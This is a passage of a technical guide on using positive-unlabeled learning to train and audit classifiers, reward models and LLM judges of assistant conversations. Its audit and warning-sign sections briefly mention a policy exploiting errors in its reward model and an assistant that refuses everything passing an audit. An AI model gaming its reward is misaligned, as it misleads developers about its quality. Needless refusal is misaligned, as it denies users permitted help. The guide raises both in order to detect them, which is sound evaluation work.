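Most other measures go wrong if the company counts unmarked conversations as bad:

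| Measure | Unmarked counted as bad | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 22% | 87% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 86% |
| AUROC of a perfect ranking | 0.74 | 1 |

The apparent precision is the true precision multiplied by the label frequency, 0.25. The AUROC, here the probability that a random marked conversation scores above a random unmarked one, is too low because 52.9% of the unmarked conversations are good. Even a perfect ranking places a marked good conversation above an unmarked good one only half the time. If h is the share of good conversations among the unmarked ones, then

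apparent AUROC = h/2 + (1 − h) · true AUROC

A classifier with a higher apparent AUROC therefore also has a higher true one, on average over random samples.

Uneven marking breaks this relationship. Suppose 60% of conversations on each topic are good, and users mark 40% of the good everyday conversations but only 10% of the good sensitive ones. A classifier that detects only the topic has a true AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing. But because marked conversations are mostly everyday ones, its apparent AUROC is 0.68, which the formula converts to an estimated true AUROC of 0.875.

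Saunders and Freitas (2022), in *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, reviewed 51 papers that proposed PU methods. In 42 of them, researchers took ordinary labeled data, hid some of the positive labels for training and tested the result on fully labeled data. This gives exact scores, but it shows only that a method works when labels go missing in the way the researchers chose. Nine of the 42 tried only one share of hidden positives. Five other papers reported the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, on real PU data without mentioning that the figure relied on SCAR.

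For an assistant, the share of bad conversations that a classifier accepts is more informative than the F-measure. The company has already estimated this share at 20% for its own classifier. Saunders and Freitas recommend the F-measure over accuracy because positives are usually rare in PU data, but for an assistant the positives are good conversations, which are usually common. If 95% of conversations are good, a classifier that accepts everything has a precision of 95%, a recall of 100% and an F-measure of 0.97, even though it rejects no bad conversations.

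### Choosing settings without labeled negatives

Every training method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate and when to stop. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, the 2025 benchmark mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues observe that many PU methods use validation data with labeled negatives to choose them, citing three examples. A company without labeled negatives could not choose settings this way, so it should not expect to match the published results.

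The benchmark tests two criteria that need only positive and unlabeled data. The first, proxy accuracy, is

2π · (share of held-out positives accepted) + (share of the population rejected)

For the company's classifier, this is 1.08 + 0.38 = 1.46. Subtracting π gives 0.86, the true accuracy. The second criterion is the apparent AUROC, which doesn't require π.

Wang and colleagues compared 17 methods on two sets of photographs, a set of handwritten digits, and a set of printed letters. They trained each method with ten random combinations of settings on each of three splits of the data, and saved results every 100 steps. They then used each criterion to pick a model from these results. The table shows the accuracy of some of the methods on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs. "Calibrated" means the marked examples also count as part of the unlabeled set, which is the correction for one-sample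 data described earlier.

| Method | Chosen with true labels | Chosen by proxy accuracy | Chosen by apparent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased risk | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.1% |
| Unbiased risk, calibrated | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.2% |
| Non-negative risk | 82.4% | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| Non-negative risk, calibrated | 86.4% | 85.5% | 86.0% |
| Dist-PU | 83.6% | 81.6% | 79.3% |
| Dist-PU, calibrated | 88.5% | 87.1% | 87.4% |
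| P3MIX-E | 74.0% | 72.7% | 50.0% |
| Holistic-PU | 81.8% | 50.2% | 50.0% |

Selecting models by proxy accuracy instead of with labeled negatives lowered accuracy by less than three points for every method except Holistic-PU. For Holistic-PU, the selected models accepted almost everything. The theory does not predict this, because such a model should score about 30 points lower on proxy accuracy than one that is 82% accurate.

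The apparent AUROC has a more predictable weakness, which is that it measures ranking and ignores the cutoff. A model selected by it can therefore rank examples well but accept all of them. The P3MIX-E models selected this way had an AUROC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 50%. A company that uses this criterion should set the cutoff separately, for instance so that the model accepts 95% of held-out marked conversations.

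Calibration changed the order of the methods considerably. With proxy accuracy as the criterion, the 2015 unbiased risk ranked 13th of the 17 methods without calibration. Once the methods designed for two-sample data were calibrated, it rose to sixth and Dist-PU rose from tenth to first. The paper says calibration consistently improves these methods, but when the researchers divided the same photographs into positives and negatives differently, calibration lowered Dist-PU's accuracy, and the calibrated method ranked 12th. The company therefore can't pick a method from a published ranking and should compare a few on its own data.

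*PU-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger comparison, with 18 methods, eight datasets and 2,880 evaluations. It also varied the label frequency and the selection bias, which matter a great deal for user feedback. However, Wang and colleagues point out that PU-Bench assumes a validation set with true labels, so its scores may be higher than a company without labeled bad examples could achieve.

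### Auditing a language model that judges responses

Developers often have a language model pick the better of two responses, which is much cheaper than asking people. But these judges have biases, such as a preference for longer answers. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats correcting such a judge as a PU problem. The positives are comparisons in which a person has picked the better response. The unlabeled examples are comparisons that only the judge has evaluated, and the hidden positives among them are those where a person would agree with the judge.

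Their method, PUAudit, has four steps:

1. Use a reward model to turn each response into a list of numbers, subtract the losing response's numbers from the winner's, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction of the supposed improvement.
2. Within each type of question, keep the 70% of human-checked comparisons whose winning responses are most typical, then the 70% of those whose directions are closest to the average.
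3. Match a share m of the judge's comparisons to the human-checked ones that point in the most similar directions.
4. Reverse the judge's decision wherever a comparison received less than half as much matching weight as the best-matched one.

The third step uses partial optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one collection to part of another. If Γᵢⱼ is the weight matched between human-checked comparison i and judge's comparison j, and zᵢ and zⱼ are their directions, the method minimizes

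Σ (1 − cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)) · Γᵢⱼ

The weights must add up to m, and no comparison can contribute more than an equal share of its own collection. Ordinary optimal transport would match every comparison, including those the judge got wrong.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the matching finds only correct decisions, with high probability, if m is no larger than the share of correct decisions. They assume that correct decisions point in roughly the same direction and that mistakes point elsewhere. For a separate robustness result, they assume that biases such as length are nearly at right angles to quality.

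The assumption of a shared direction is doubtful for safety. Refusing may be the better response to a harmful request, while answering is usually better for a harmless one, so the two improvements could point in nearly opposite directions. If most of the human-checked comparisons favor answering, PUAudit could reverse judge decisions that correctly favored refusal.

The researchers tested PUAudit on human preferences from Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, two public datasets of response comparisons. The table shows how often the judge agreed with people.

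| Judge | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Programming | 58.4% | 67.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Factual | 53.0% | 66.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Other | 37.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Programming | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Writing | 68.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Mixed | 78.0% | 80.0% |

The largest gain, in the third row, is less impressive than it looks because the judge chose between two responses, and reversing every decision would have raised agreement to 62.4%. The better judges gained about two points.

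PUAudit also helped in many cases when the researchers tried to mislead the judge. In one test, they added an irrelevant paragraph about the assistant's love of pasta to the response the judge had rejected. PUAudit raised Qwen's agreement with people in this test from 58.2% to 71.7% on mathematics, but lowered it by 2.5 points on advice questions.

The results depend heavily on the reward model and on m. When one general-purpose text encoder replaced the reward model, PUAudit reversed every decision, and agreement fell from 69% to 31%. In a test where the judge was right 78.1% of the time, setting m to 0.9 raised agreement to 81.2%, but 0.7 lowered it to 74.9% and 0.5 to 61.8%. When m is low, the method reverses many correct decisions because they go unmatched. The researchers estimate m by measuring how often the judge agrees with people on held-out comparisons. Those comparisons must include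 the judge's mistakes, so the method still requires some labeled negatives.

*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up method by some of the same researchers, makes direct use of such mistakes. It starts with a small set of human-checked comparisons and estimates the probability that each of the judge's other decisions is right. It trains a small network on the checked comparisons, passes evidence from them to similar unchecked ones, and asks people about uncertain cases. It then repeats the process with the new labels, whether they confirm or contradict the judge.

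On programming questions, AURA raised GPT-5.4's agreement with people from 63.9% to 67.2% using about 101 human labels. Four standard methods with 590 labels each did worse than the unaided judge. With Qwen2.5 7B as the judge, agreement rose from 53.7% to 77.7% using about 279 labels, although individual runs differed by up to 10 points. PUAudit gained only 1.4 points on what appears to be the same set of 8,884 comparisons.

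Choosing which cases people should check helped only a little in a separate test with Gemini 2.5 Flash. AURA gained 3.3 points when it chose the cases and 2.8 when it picked them at random. Random cases also show how often the judge is right, whereas uncertain cases would make it look worse than it is. Even after correction, GPT-5.4 disagreed with people on about a third of the programming comparisons, so the company still needs people to check a random sample.

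### What a small random audit adds

Suppose reviewers judge 200 random conversations from the log and find 120 good ones and 80 bad ones. If users mark everyday conversations more readily than sensitive ones, the classifier might accept only 99 of the good ones (82.5%), compared with 90% of the marked conversations. It might also accept 25 of the bad ones (31%), instead of the 20% that the company calculated from the marks. Its precision would then be 80% instead of 87%. These measurements don't depend on SCAR or π, though the margins of error are about 7 percentage points for the share of good conversations accepted and 10 for the share of bad ones.

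If bad responses are rare, an audit may find none. Suppose reviewers judge 300 random responses from the newly trained assistant and all are acceptable. If 1% of its responses were bad, the probability of this result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no bad responses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 judgments. At five minutes each, 300 judgments take 25 hours and 3,000 take 250 hours.

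| Bad responses found in 300 | Upper limit on the bad rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

An assistant's true rate of bad responses has to be well below 1% for it to pass such an audit reliably. If the rate is 0.5%, reviewers will find at least one bad response 78% of the time. If reviewers fail to recognize half of the bad responses they see, the upper limit on the true rate after finding none is 2%.

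The sample has to include filtered-out conversations. Saunders and Freitas describe the ideal test as checking the true labels of the unlabeled examples, or at least of some that the model confidently calls positive. Checking only those confident positives measures precision but doesn't count the good examples that the model rejected. In the company's log, a sample of kept conversations would show that 7.5% are bad, but not that the filter had removed 1,050 good ones.

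The company could instead split 300 judgments equally among kept and removed conversations on each topic. About 25 of the 75 removed sensitive conversations would be good, which suggests about 900 good ones among all 2,700 removed. About 68 of the 75 kept sensitive conversations would be good, which suggests about 2,100 good ones among all 2,300 kept. The filter therefore keeps about 70% of good sensitive conversations. The same calculation gives about 95% for everyday ones.

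If a filter blocks some of the assistant's responses before users see them, an audit of delivered responses measures the assistant and filter together. Measuring the assistant alone requires auditing the blocked responses too. Reviewers should also count needless refusals as bad, or an assistant that refuses everything will pass.

Results for the whole log can hide problems with a rare topic. If legal disputes make up 10% of traffic, a random sample of 300 conversations contains about 30 about them. Finding no bad ones among those 30 shows only that the rate for legal disputes is below about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 judgments per topic. If the company samples every topic equally, it has to weight each topic's rate by its share of traffic to report an overall rate.

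### Warning signs

The company can make several checks with the data it already has, plus a small audit:

- The estimated risk, or the estimated share of bad conversations accepted, is negative. If this happens only on training data, the model has probably memorized the marks. If it also happens on held-out data, π may be too high or the marks may be unrepresentative, unless the sample is so small that chance could explain it.
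- The estimated share of bad conversations accepted changes greatly within the plausible range for π. The company then needs a better estimate of π before it relies on the result.
- The apparent AUROC is too high. Under SCAR it cannot exceed 1 − h/2, apart from chance, which is 0.74 for the company. The reward model that Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions scored 0.85, which is above the limit if more than 30% of the responses without hearts were good. In that case, it had partly learned which good responses attract hearts.
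- Good responses of one kind get lower scores. The company can compare the scores of correct refusals with those of good direct answers, using responses that reviewers have judged. It can do the same for rare topics. If a classifier accepts 57 of 60 good everyday conversations but only 42 of 60 good sensitive ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.
- The model accepts almost everything or almost nothing. Its ranking may still be useful with a different cutoff, as it was for P3MIX-E.
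- The reward keeps rising during training, but reviewers see no improvement in new random samples. The policy may be exploiting errors in the reward model, and the company should stop training until it has found out what the extra reward is for.
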